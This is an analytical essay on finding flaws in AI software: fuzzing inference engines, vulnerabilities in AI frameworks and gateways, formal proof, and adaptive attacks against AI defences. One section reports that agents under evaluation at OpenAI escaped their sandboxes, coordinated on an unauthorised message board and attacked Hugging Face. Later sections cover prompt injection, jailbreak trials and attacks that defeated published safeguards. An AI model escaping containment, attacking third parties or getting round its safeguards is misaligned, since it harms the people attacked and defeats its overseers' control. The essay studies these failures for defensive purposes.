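Combinatorial testing lets developers look for faults without trying every configuration. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions must hold together before a fault causes a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. If no fault in a program has a count above n, tests that cover every combination of values for any n settings will trigger all the faults, even though they leave out most complete configurations.

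The saving is enormous because each test covers many combinations at once. There are 593,775 ways to choose six settings out of 30, and each choice has 64 on/off combinations, for a total of about 38 million. A random configuration has a 1/64 chance of including any particular one of them. After 1,109 random configurations, the expected number still missing falls below one, so at least one set of 1,109 configurations must include them all. Running that set at one test a second takes less than 19 minutes.

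The evidence that failures involve few conditions is fairly broad. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen a fault that needed seven conditions. NIST, the American standards agency where much of this work was done, calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

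The published counts may overrepresent simple failures. The 109 recalls came from a set of 342, and the other 233 reports did not contain enough information to count the conditions that triggered each failure. Failures that nobody can reproduce are probably more common in that group. However, Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to be harder to trigger than those in software still under development, and their data did not show this.

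Choosing the settings and values to test is the larger difficulty. For a quantity that varies continuously, testers divide its range into classes that they expect to behave alike, and try one value from each. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight after a numerical conversion failed in its software. A horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4 was enough by itself to cause the failure. Testing every pair of settings, or every combination of six, would have missed the fault unless someone had thought to include a velocity that high.

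Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for programs where failures depend on a sequence of events. An inference engine has both properties. It continually selects which requests to process together, and its cache holds results from earlier processing.

### Valid requests that fail together

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults of this sort with a fuzzer they built, called GRIEF. Its inputs are schedules of requests, which specify what each client sends, when it arrives, which requests begin with the same text, and which ones a client cancels halfway. GRIEF shifts the timing, adds or removes events, or splices parts of two schedules together, and it uses signals such as delays and cache activity to choose which schedules to vary next. The requests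 all follow the engine's documented rules, so a test that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Failures are harder to recognise in a language model's engine than in an image library, where a crash reveals them. A language model can give two different answers to the same question even when the engine has no fault. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule with random sampling switched off and finds the first token where the answers differ. It classifies the difference as harmless if the original token was nearly tied with the new one, but flags it as evidence of a fault if the original token has become much less likely.

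The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference engine. Their May 2026 paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers had confirmed ten of them, and two had CVE numbers. By July the totals were 16 vulnerabilities, ten confirmed and four with CVE numbers, according to the university's announcement (Brachfeld, 2026).

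One of them crashed SGLang, but only when four conditions coincided:

- The cache was close to full.
- The prompts had mixed lengths, some of them near the point where the engine splits a long prompt into pieces.
- Requests for the base model arrived together with requests for two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model.
- Six requests for one of the adapters arrived within a few milliseconds.

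SGLang handled each of these conditions individually. GRIEF triggered the crash after about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts, and replaying its schedule of 53 events crashes a fresh server in around ten seconds. The crash required four conditions together, which is within the limit of six that Kuhn and colleagues observed. But a burst lasting a few milliseconds does not appear in any list of settings, so a combinatorial tester would have had to think of it first.

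Another fault let a single client starve the others on a vLLM server. In normal conditions, eight clients waited a median of 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and the server completed 3,618 of their requests. Then one more client began sending the same kind of valid request over and over, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the original clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of nearly 19 seconds. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal once the extra client stopped.

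The most worrying faults break the isolation between users. Zhao and colleagues gave a vLLM server arithmetic problems with known answers, either alone, alongside an ordinary request, or alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone. In all ten trials with the trigger request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63. Its explanation was as fluent as before, so a user would naturally blame the model rather than the server.

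Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session in some cases, which is more serious. The paper's main isolation experiment does not show this. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with three unrelated texts and the affected answers stayed exactly the same, so they infer that the fault does not copy one user's words into another's answer.

Whether that fault even exists is now disputed. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the fault's entry in an open vulnerability database, was still labeled "disputed" when it last changed in late October, and notes that the proposed repair did not work. It also quotes a third party who offers an innocent explanation. vLLM groups requests into batches according to when they arrive, and batches of different shapes can use different numerical routines, which add numbers in a different order and round them differently.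 These small rounding differences can change an answer.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out rounding by dismissing near-ties and by checking that an ordinary companion request left the answers unchanged. Neither precaution is conclusive, since the trigger could have produced batch shapes that the ordinary request did not. Rounding would also explain why the trigger's text made no difference. The isolation result is therefore weaker evidence than the crash and the starvation, which rounding cannot explain.

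Leaks between users are nevertheless a real problem in this software. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM before version 0.27.0. If a number in the code grew too large for the space reserved for it, a user could receive part or all of another user's result from the same batch. If a service like Hiring Assistant ran such a version, a recruiter could in principle read a summary meant for someone else, as in the imagined cache fault. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* describes another vLLM flaw, which a combination of individually valid requests could trigger.

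GRIEF required no secret knowledge. It began as a project in an advanced university course, and vLLM's own programmers could have built something similar. The students' advantage was a different idea of what counts as a test input. But they ran synthetic prompts on their own servers, so they lacked the knowledge of real use that only operators have. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work study how people configure these engines and what mix of requests they send.

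### Knowledge that stays with users

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to another place in a form that people there can use. Users' knowledge of their own needs and surroundings is often sticky, while developers have most of the knowledge about how to build a solution.

Sharing an operational profile is difficult even for an operator willing to disclose it. To give its profile to vLLM's programmers, LinkedIn would have to record its traffic, remove personal details without changing the patterns that matter, and document its settings and hardware. The programmers would then need similar machines to reproduce those conditions. LinkedIn would also have to know which details were worth sending, and an operator that has seen only its own traffic may not realise that anything about it is unusual.

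When it is too hard to get the information to the developer, it can be easier for the user to make the change. Apache is open-source, so the webmasters who run it can alter it themselves. Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel surveyed some of them for a study of Apache's security functions, published in 2003. They asked how much each webmaster needed each of 45 functions, how satisfied they were with what Apache provided, and whether they had written changes of their own. Of 131 technically skilled respondents, 25 (19.1%) had done so. The respondents' needs differed so much that no standard version could have suited them all, and those who had modified the software were significantly more satisfied than skilled users who had not.

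This evidence supports the claim about unmet needs better than the claim about faults. The webmasters reported how satisfied they were, but nobody tested whether their changes had made the servers safer, and a webmaster could be satisfied with a change that had introduced a new vulnerability.

Older research on physical products suggests that a developer could not get most of the benefit by hiring a few exceptional users. In four studies of scientific instruments, process equipment and sports equipment, 74 of the 78 users with recorded innovations had developed only one major innovation each. The knowledge behind each innovation presumably came from that user's own circumstances, and a developer could not easily have predicted whose circumstances would matter next. Finding a fault is a different task from inventing equipment, but it can also depend on local conditions.

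Developers can reduce their ignorance of how a system is used. OpenAI could replay real conversations through an unreleased model because it hosts its own chatbot and already had the records. The programmers of an open-source engine have no such records unless operators share them. Even a developer who can see all of a system's traffic can be wrong about the conditions the system is running under, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

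### An attack that began as a test

That month, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026) reproduces the opening of their report, which describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, each in a separate sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

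Separate sandboxes make sense if each agent works alone. Once the agents could communicate, OpenAI was running one large joint operation instead of many separate tests, and it had not seen these conditions of use even though they were in its own laboratory. The faults that GRIEF triggered are similar in that each request is harmless by itself and the combination causes the failure.

Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face is now a legal question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint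 also notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped the testing environment.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS in August that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said Bonta had singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

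These statements conflict less than they seem to. Delangue was describing a particular event, which could well have been the first autonomous attack of its kind. Bonta was arguing about a broader category, dangerous models escaping a weak test environment, and OpenAI implied in its reply that the whole industry knew about the general problem. The decade of warnings is weak evidence by itself, because an engineer could not have worked out from "AI may carry out cyberattacks" which part of the test environment to repair.

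The alleged earlier escapes matter much more. They would have shown OpenAI, before July, that its containment was failing and roughly where to look. No court has yet ruled on whether they happened as Bonta describes. If they did, an outside examiner could have helped mainly by making OpenAI act on evidence it already had.

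## Flaws outsiders have found in AI frameworks

Most of the flaws that outsiders have reported in AI frameworks are of kinds that programmers have known about for decades. This counts against the claim that developers cannot foresee what will go wrong, since anyone can look up a known kind of flaw. It is less of a problem for the proposed remedy, because outsiders found flaws that the developers had missed.

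### What the counts contain

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, then popular libraries for building neural networks. The researchers, who worked at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in third-party packages that the frameworks used, and 11 were in OpenCV, a library that reads images and video. Caffe alone depended on more than 130 such packages.

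One OpenCV fault was in the code that reads the colour table in a BMP image. The code reserved room for 256 colours but copied in as many as the file specified, and an attacker can set that number to anything. The researchers used such an image to take remote control of a sample Caffe program.

Outsiders found the flaws mostly with ordinary fuzzing, which worked well on the code that reads images but poorly on the neural network itself. Such a fuzzer looks for inputs that take new paths through the code, but nearly every image passes through the same layers of arithmetic. An input that makes a layer divide by zero can therefore follow a path the fuzzer has already taken millions of times. Böhme's estimate also counts paths, so it would have the same weakness.

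The largest count comes from *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which collected 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, using records up to January 2023. Public databases held only 443 CVE entries for the five projects, so the researchers found the rest by searching accepted code changes on GitHub for words such as "overflow" and "crash". They tuned the search against TensorFlow's own security advisories, and two of them independently read and labelled the results.

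Most of the 3,049 are therefore repairs that looked relevant to security, and nobody checked whether an attacker could have exploited each flaw. The count also omits unrepaired flaws and does not separate outsiders' discoveries from the developers' own. TensorFlow accounts for 2,154 of the total, but this may reflect good record-keeping more than bad code. It was the only one of the five projects that published security advisories, and it had 407 CVE entries. PyTorch had one, although the search found 217 vulnerabilities in it.

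The largest group of flaws, with 950 cases, came from mishandling memory and other resources, for example by using a block of memory after releasing it. Another 418 came from faulty calculations, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the space reserved for it. About 97% of the flaws involving deep-learning concepts came from a missing check on an algorithm's parameters or on a tensor, the array of numbers that these libraries work on. For instance, a function might require a three-dimensional array but receive an empty one.

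Lai and colleagues could not fit nearly 9% of the flaws into the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weaknesses, so they proposed extra categories for tensors, models and graphics chips. These categories probably help programmers find the faulty line, but they don't seem to describe new kinds of mistake. Failing to check the shape of a tensor, for example, is a special case of failing to check an input.

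Fixing these flaws was harder than their simple causes suggest. PyTorch could crash on a machine whose graphics chips differed in power, and the error message sent developers looking in the wrong place. Reviewers who did not know an algorithm well tended to assume that its code was correct. OpenCV's developers had to fix one fault twice because they misjudged an outside library, and their first patch slowed the program badly and sometimes produced wrong results. Many patch descriptions gave the symptom but not the cause, so reviewers had little to check the fix against.

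Neither study covers the agent toolkits and gateways that spread after 2023. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. Injection flaws, which let an attacker's text run as code or as a command, were the most common. Unsafe loading of saved data was also among the most common. The study found no new kind of weakness in the code.

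That finding depends partly on how people file advisories. One of the 295 concerned spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to older text-processing tools. It was correctly labelled code injection, but the label omits that the attack ran through prompt templates and text the model had written. GitHub's form has no field for a model's role. When Shifat and colleagues relabelled 100 advisories using a list of risks specific to language models, 18 involved prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads, and 20 involved giving a model more power than it needed. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly divides its dataset of 116 vulnerabilities into those with a model in the loop and the rest.

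The same mistakes also recur across projects. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 251 vulnerabilities that 18 projects had disclosed since January 2024. In seven of the projects, attackers could make the software fetch a web address they chose. In five, loading a model could run code hidden in it.

### Code that travelled between inference engines

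Python, the language of most AI frameworks, includes a module called pickle that saves an object as a small program for rebuilding it. Loading a pickle runs that program, so model weight formats that use pickle are unsafe.

In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models, accepted pickles over a network connection without checking who had sent them. The programmers presumably assumed that only the software's own processes would connect, but whether outsiders can reach a connection depends on how each operator sets up the network. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that thousands of connections using the same messaging library were open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, though not all of the connections necessarily accepted pickles.

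Meta fixed its code in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical flawed code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The faulty file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their code in May 2025, and Modular did so in June. When Oligo published its account, SGLang was only partly fixed and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still unfixed.

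An operator might run two engines from different organisations in the hope that one flaw would not affect both. But engines that contain the same copied code can share a flaw, so an attacker who has studied one engine can attack several. Fixes spread less easily than the code did, because a project that fixes its own copy may not know who else has one. Open-source AI projects compete on speed, and it is normal for them to borrow a fast design from a rival, so Oligo doesn't blame the copying on carelessness.

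The same mistake can also appear in two projects without copying. Dong and colleagues describe two tools for training existing models further, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. Both let a user name an adapter to load and passed it to a function that could run code hidden in the adapter. LLaMA-Factory loaded the adapter directly, while ms-swift built a command and launched it as a separate program, so a search for similar code would have missed the resemblance.

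### Model settings that ran as code

Two of the libraries in which Unit 42 found flaws in 2025 accepted only Safetensors files, the format recommended as a safer replacement for pickle. A malicious model could still take over the machine that loaded it.

Salesforce's Uni2TS library forecasts trends in data over time, and FlexTok, a library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, processes images. A third library, NVIDIA's NeMo, is a general framework for building models. Besides weights, a model needs settings that specify which components to assemble and how. All three libraries passed these settings to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra reads a name from the settings and creates the component with that name.

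Hydra would run any Python function that the settings named, including functions that execute whatever text they receive. The developers used it only to create their own components and seem to have assumed that it could do nothing else. Safetensors worked as designed, since loading the weights ran no code. But the libraries then ran the functions named in the settings that came with the weights, and FlexTok could even take those settings from inside the Safetensors file. The format's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the programs that use it, which can still be unsafe.

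Unit 42 told the developers about the flaws in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers fixed their code in June, Salesforce did so on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. The NeMo flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way.

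### What LangChain trusted

Vladimir Tokarev, a researcher at the data-security company Cyera, reported three vulnerabilities in LangChain and LangGraph on 3 December 2025. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) traces each to something the code accepted without checking.

| What the code trusted | How an attacker could supply it | What the attacker could get | Days from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
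| Field names in a search of saved conversations | Through an application that lets users choose the field | Other people's conversations | 6 |
| A marker that identifies LangChain's own saved objects | Through a model's reply | Keys and passwords held by the server | 20 |
| A file path in a prompt template | By sharing a template with other users | Some of the server's files | 113 |

The search flaw in one of LangGraph's database components allows SQL injection, in which a user's text changes the meaning of a database query. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this, but LangGraph's programmers protected only the values that people search for and inserted field names directly into the query. They apparently expected those names to come only from other programmers, but an application built on LangGraph might well let its users choose them.

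Of the three flaws, the marker flaw is the hardest to blame on neglect. When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it adds a marker, and when it restores saved data, it treats anything with that marker as its own. An attacker who can influence a model's reply may be able to get the marker into it. Several common LangChain features routinely save and restore replies, and a default option allowed the restored object to fetch a secret from the server's settings. Confusing data with instructions is an old mistake, but before language models, very little software had to consider that an attacker might have written its own output.

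The flaw cannot have been extremely obscure, because another researcher, Yarden Porat, reported it on 4 December, the day after Tokarev did (Paganini, 2025, *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*).

### LiteLLM's missing permission check

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to models from many providers. It holds a company's keys for those providers and gives each user a role, such as administrator or read-only user. But it did not check the user's role before accepting changes to its own configuration. Anyone with a valid account could therefore reconfigure the gateway, read files from the server or take over an administrator's account.

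At least two outside firms found the broken access control in LiteLLM's config endpoint. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) credits Lakera, an AI-security company. Timo Müller of the consultancy SEC Consult also found the flaw, on 24 February 2026. His *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* records that he wrote to the developer two days later and got an acknowledgement only after asking again on 10 March. A patch appeared on 1 April, 34 days after his first message. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that attempts to exploit the flaw reached its decoy servers on 7 April, the day after the CVE entry appeared.

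The flaw was in the news again in October, when the security company Check Point published a detailed analysis of it and of a second flaw, which let users redirect the gateway's requests and capture the providers' keys. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* notes that fixes for both had been available since April.

Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, disclosed other mistakes along with the missing check. Independent researchers had reported that LiteLLM stored passwords with weak protection or none. Veria Labs, an auditor the company had hired, found that an optional login feature identified users by only the first 20 characters of their access tokens, which can be the same for different people.

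The two executives concluded that the project "needed more external eyes" and opened a bug bounty. At first it paid only for reports of supply-chain attacks and of access without an account. Exploiting the missing permission check required an account, so Lakera and Müller would have earned nothing for reporting it.

The April repair left the same omission elsewhere in LiteLLM. Two requests for testing a connection to an outside tool also accepted any valid account, so any user could run commands on the server through them. The developers fixed these in a later version, and by June attackers were exploiting them, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code.

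### Foresight or neglect

Christopher Jess, a manager at the application-security company Black Duck, called the LiteLLM flaws "familiar application security failures" (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). Check Point itself placed both in "well understood classes of security error" (ITPro, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*). These judgments were made in hindsight, so whether the flaws were foreseeable still depends on whether a competent developer would have known where to look from descriptions already in circulation.

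A developer could clearly have foreseen the LiteLLM flaw by going through the finite list of requests the gateway accepts and asking who should be allowed to make each one. The flaw in the copied inference code was nearly as foreseeable, because the danger of pickle was widely documented. But Oligo notes that the documentation of convenience functions like the one these projects called rarely mentions this danger.

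Hydra is a better example of limited foresight. Its documentation contained no warning about running attackers' code until after Unit 42's discovery, and the developers of Uni2TS and FlexTok had already chosen the safe file format. To foresee the flaw, they would have had to notice that Hydra, a tool they trusted, could do more than they were using it for. They might have learned this by reading its documentation closely, but they had no particular reason to do so.

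Dong and colleagues gave a set of language-model agents eight published vulnerabilities and had them search 20 other projects for the same mistakes. The agents found more than 20 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and the projects' developers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time the paper appeared. Public descriptions of flaws in other projects were enough to find these vulnerabilities, so the developers could have found them too with more effort.

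"Neglect" may be a harsh word for this. Dong and colleagues' sample contained 142 AI infrastructure projects that began in 2024, 262 from 2025, and 148 from the first three months of 2026. Much of this code is new, and under the k/t law new code has the highest failure rate. A small team that ships features every week may know about the problem of missing permission checks but never set aside a day to look for them.

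On this evidence, outsiders have mostly supplied labour and attention, which a developer could also buy, as LiteLLM's developer did when it hired Veria Labs. But the evidence may be biased towards this conclusion, because researchers who scan for known problems such as pickle will find those problems, and no one can file an advisory without a category. Unfamiliar flaws, such as the timing-dependent crash that GRIEF found, could therefore be more common than the counts suggest.

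### Removing a whole class of flaw

The repairs to the Hydra flaw show how removing a whole class of flaw, as Safetensors did for weights, differs from fixing instances one at a time.

Hydra's maintainers wrote a list of dangerous functions for it to refuse. Such a list works only if the maintainers foresee every dangerous name, and Unit 42 found Hydra's list trivially easy to evade because the same function is often available under several names. Hydra's documentation advises users not to rely on the list alone. NVIDIA took the opposite approach in NeMo, which now looks up what each name refers to and runs it only if it is a component that a model should need. NVIDIA's programmers had to know only what their own library legitimately does, which is far easier than knowing everything an attacker might try.

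Such a list also refuses legitimate uses that the developer did not foresee. Safe file formats have the same drawback. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) notes that some models cannot work without running their own code, so a platform that banned all code would have to do without them. The protection also covers only the code it was written for. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw in NeMo, this time in the code that reads checkpoints (saved copies of a model). It again let an attacker's file run code.

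Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, gives each user and each part of a program only the access its job requires. A gateway built on this rule would refuse every request from ordinary users unless a programmer had explicitly allowed it. The programmer could still forget to set access, but legitimate users would then be locked out and complain, whereas the same mistake previously let in attackers, who don't report it. The rule also limits the damage from remaining flaws. LiteLLM's connection tests ran commands with all the gateway's access, though a separate process without the providers' keys could have done the same job. Least privilege cannot protect everything, because some part of a gateway has to hold the keys.

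Memory-safe languages address the largest group of flaws in the count by Lai and colleagues. TensorFlow contains more than two million lines of C and C++, which allow a program to read or write outside the memory that belongs to it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs.

Google's engineers began to write most new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code as it was. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and that their yearly number fell from 223 to fewer than 50. This was not a controlled experiment, and Google was also strengthening Android in other ways. But the large fall fits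 the theory that the newest code contains most of the faults that still matter. If that theory is right, writing new code in memory-safe languages prevents most memory-error vulnerabilities without rewriting the old code.

The same change would not have helped LiteLLM, LangChain or the libraries that used Hydra, because they are all written in Python, which is already memory-safe. Shifat and colleagues studied 295 advisories, 258 of which concerned packages from the main Python and JavaScript registries.

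### What a proof covers

Formal proof can rule out more kinds of flaw than switching programming languages can. The developer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code satisfies it for every possible input. Because this includes inputs that nobody has thought of, a proof doesn't miss rare faults the way testing can.

CompCert, a C compiler, is one of the best-known examples. Its developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in all. Every other compiler tested had errors in its middle stages, which optimise the program. The tests found none in CompCert's middle stages, which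 the proofs cover, after about six years of processor time.

Outsiders found errors in the parts of CompCert that had not been proved correct. They also found a mistake that the proof allowed. For large blocks of memory, CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too big for a PowerPC processor. The mathematical description of the processor used in the proof left out the limit on that number. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error.

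A specification for the LangChain code that saves and restores data might require plain data to come back unchanged. The faulty code broke this rule because data containing a particular marker could come back as one of the server's secrets. A programmer trying to prove that the code followed the rule would have got stuck on that case, even without thinking about attackers or language models.

LiteLLM's code for handling configuration requests could have passed a similar proof of correctness even though it didn't check whether the user was allowed to make the request. A natural specification is that, after a valid request, the new configuration matches what the user asked for, and the faulty code met that specification. The proof would have exposed the missing check only if the specification also stated who may make the request, and a programmer who forgot this in the code could easily have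 forgotten it in the specification too.

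## Why the author of a defence is a poor judge of it

People who design a defence for an AI system usually also choose the attacks that test it. They tend to pick attacks they had in mind while designing it, so an attack they overlooked will be missing from the tests as well.

### The order of moves

A defender has to choose a design and release it. An attacker can then study that design and look for something it doesn't cover. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it was designed this way for a particular defence.

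Suppose attackers hide instructions in members' profiles to mislead a recruiting agent, and the developer must choose between two filters. The table gives invented success rates for three attacks.

| | Attack A, from a published test set | Attack B, the developer's own idea | Attack C, which the developer has not thought of | The attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
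| Filter 1 | 1% | 3% | 45% | 45% |
| Filter 2 | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who tests only attack A will choose filter 1, and can truthfully report that the filter cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 1%. A developer who also tests attack B will make the same choice. If attackers picked one of the three attacks at random, filter 1 would be slightly better, since they would succeed 16% of the time against it and 18% against filter 2. But an attacker who has studied filter 1, or has tried all three attacks on it, will use C and succeed 45% of the time.

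The highest figure in each filter's row is the one that matters, and the developer can't know it without knowing every column. More tests of the same kind would not help. Attack C works nearly half the time, unlike the rare failures that turn up among millions of random queries, and the developer misses it only because nobody at the company has thought to try it.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what attackers want, know and can do. A defence's author uses the same threat model to design and test it, so a wrong assumption affects both the design and the tests. Authors also tend to keep improving a defence until their own attacks fail and only then publish it, so nearly every published defence, even a bad one, has survived its author's tests.

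### Thirteen defences out of thirteen

Researchers have repeatedly seen this with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Many researchers have proposed defences since the first work on the problem in 2013.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. They defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own limits on how much an attacker may change a picture.

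The seven defences had been tested by their authors with a standard method that adjusts a picture step by step in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. All seven made that direction hard to calculate, so the method failed to find similar pictures that still fooled the classifier. The two defences without this weakness both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One of them still named 47% of a set of small pictures correctly under attack, which was consistent with its authors' claims.

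In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explained how to test a defence properly and remarked that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. Almost no authors tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the defences they examined, which were recent and came from three leading conferences. Their attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. One common mistake the developers made was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.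 Tramèr and colleagues chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how many defences fail in general. But they did not choose papers based on whether the attacks succeeded, and they reported every case.

Developers can turn published advice into a fixed test. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of the weakness they found, and cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers of later defences began to treat the absence of these signs as enough evidence that a defence was sound.

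Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a tool that automated part of the work. It found stronger attacks than the best standard tool for ten of 24 defences, and did at least about as well on the others. An author can run such a tool without outside help, which weakens the case for outsiders somewhat. But its designers built it from techniques in existing attacks, so it mostly fills in columns of the table that somebody has already discovered.

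The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had usually put attackers' success near zero. Some developers now run adaptive tests of their own. Google did so for its Gemini models because, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains, resourceful attackers who know the defence will optimise their attacks against it.

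### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed trials of its safeguard against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers it should refuse. The safeguard uses classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and the main model's replies and block harmful ones. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. The trials concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the harmful questions in such a field.

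For the first trial in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They described the system's architecture to the participants and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten set questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

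One reported attack looked like a complete success, but Anthropic found that the classifiers had flagged the text correctly and the error was in the software around them. A team that concentrates on its classifiers can easily leave that software out of its threat model, while outside testers attack any part of the system they can reach.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the trial's goal because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because, they argued, a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. If a process has ten independent steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full instructions for each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. The argument is fair for novices, but an expert who lacks only one step needs only one answer. The questions also varied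 greatly in difficulty, with more than 30 successful reports for the easiest and four for the hardest.

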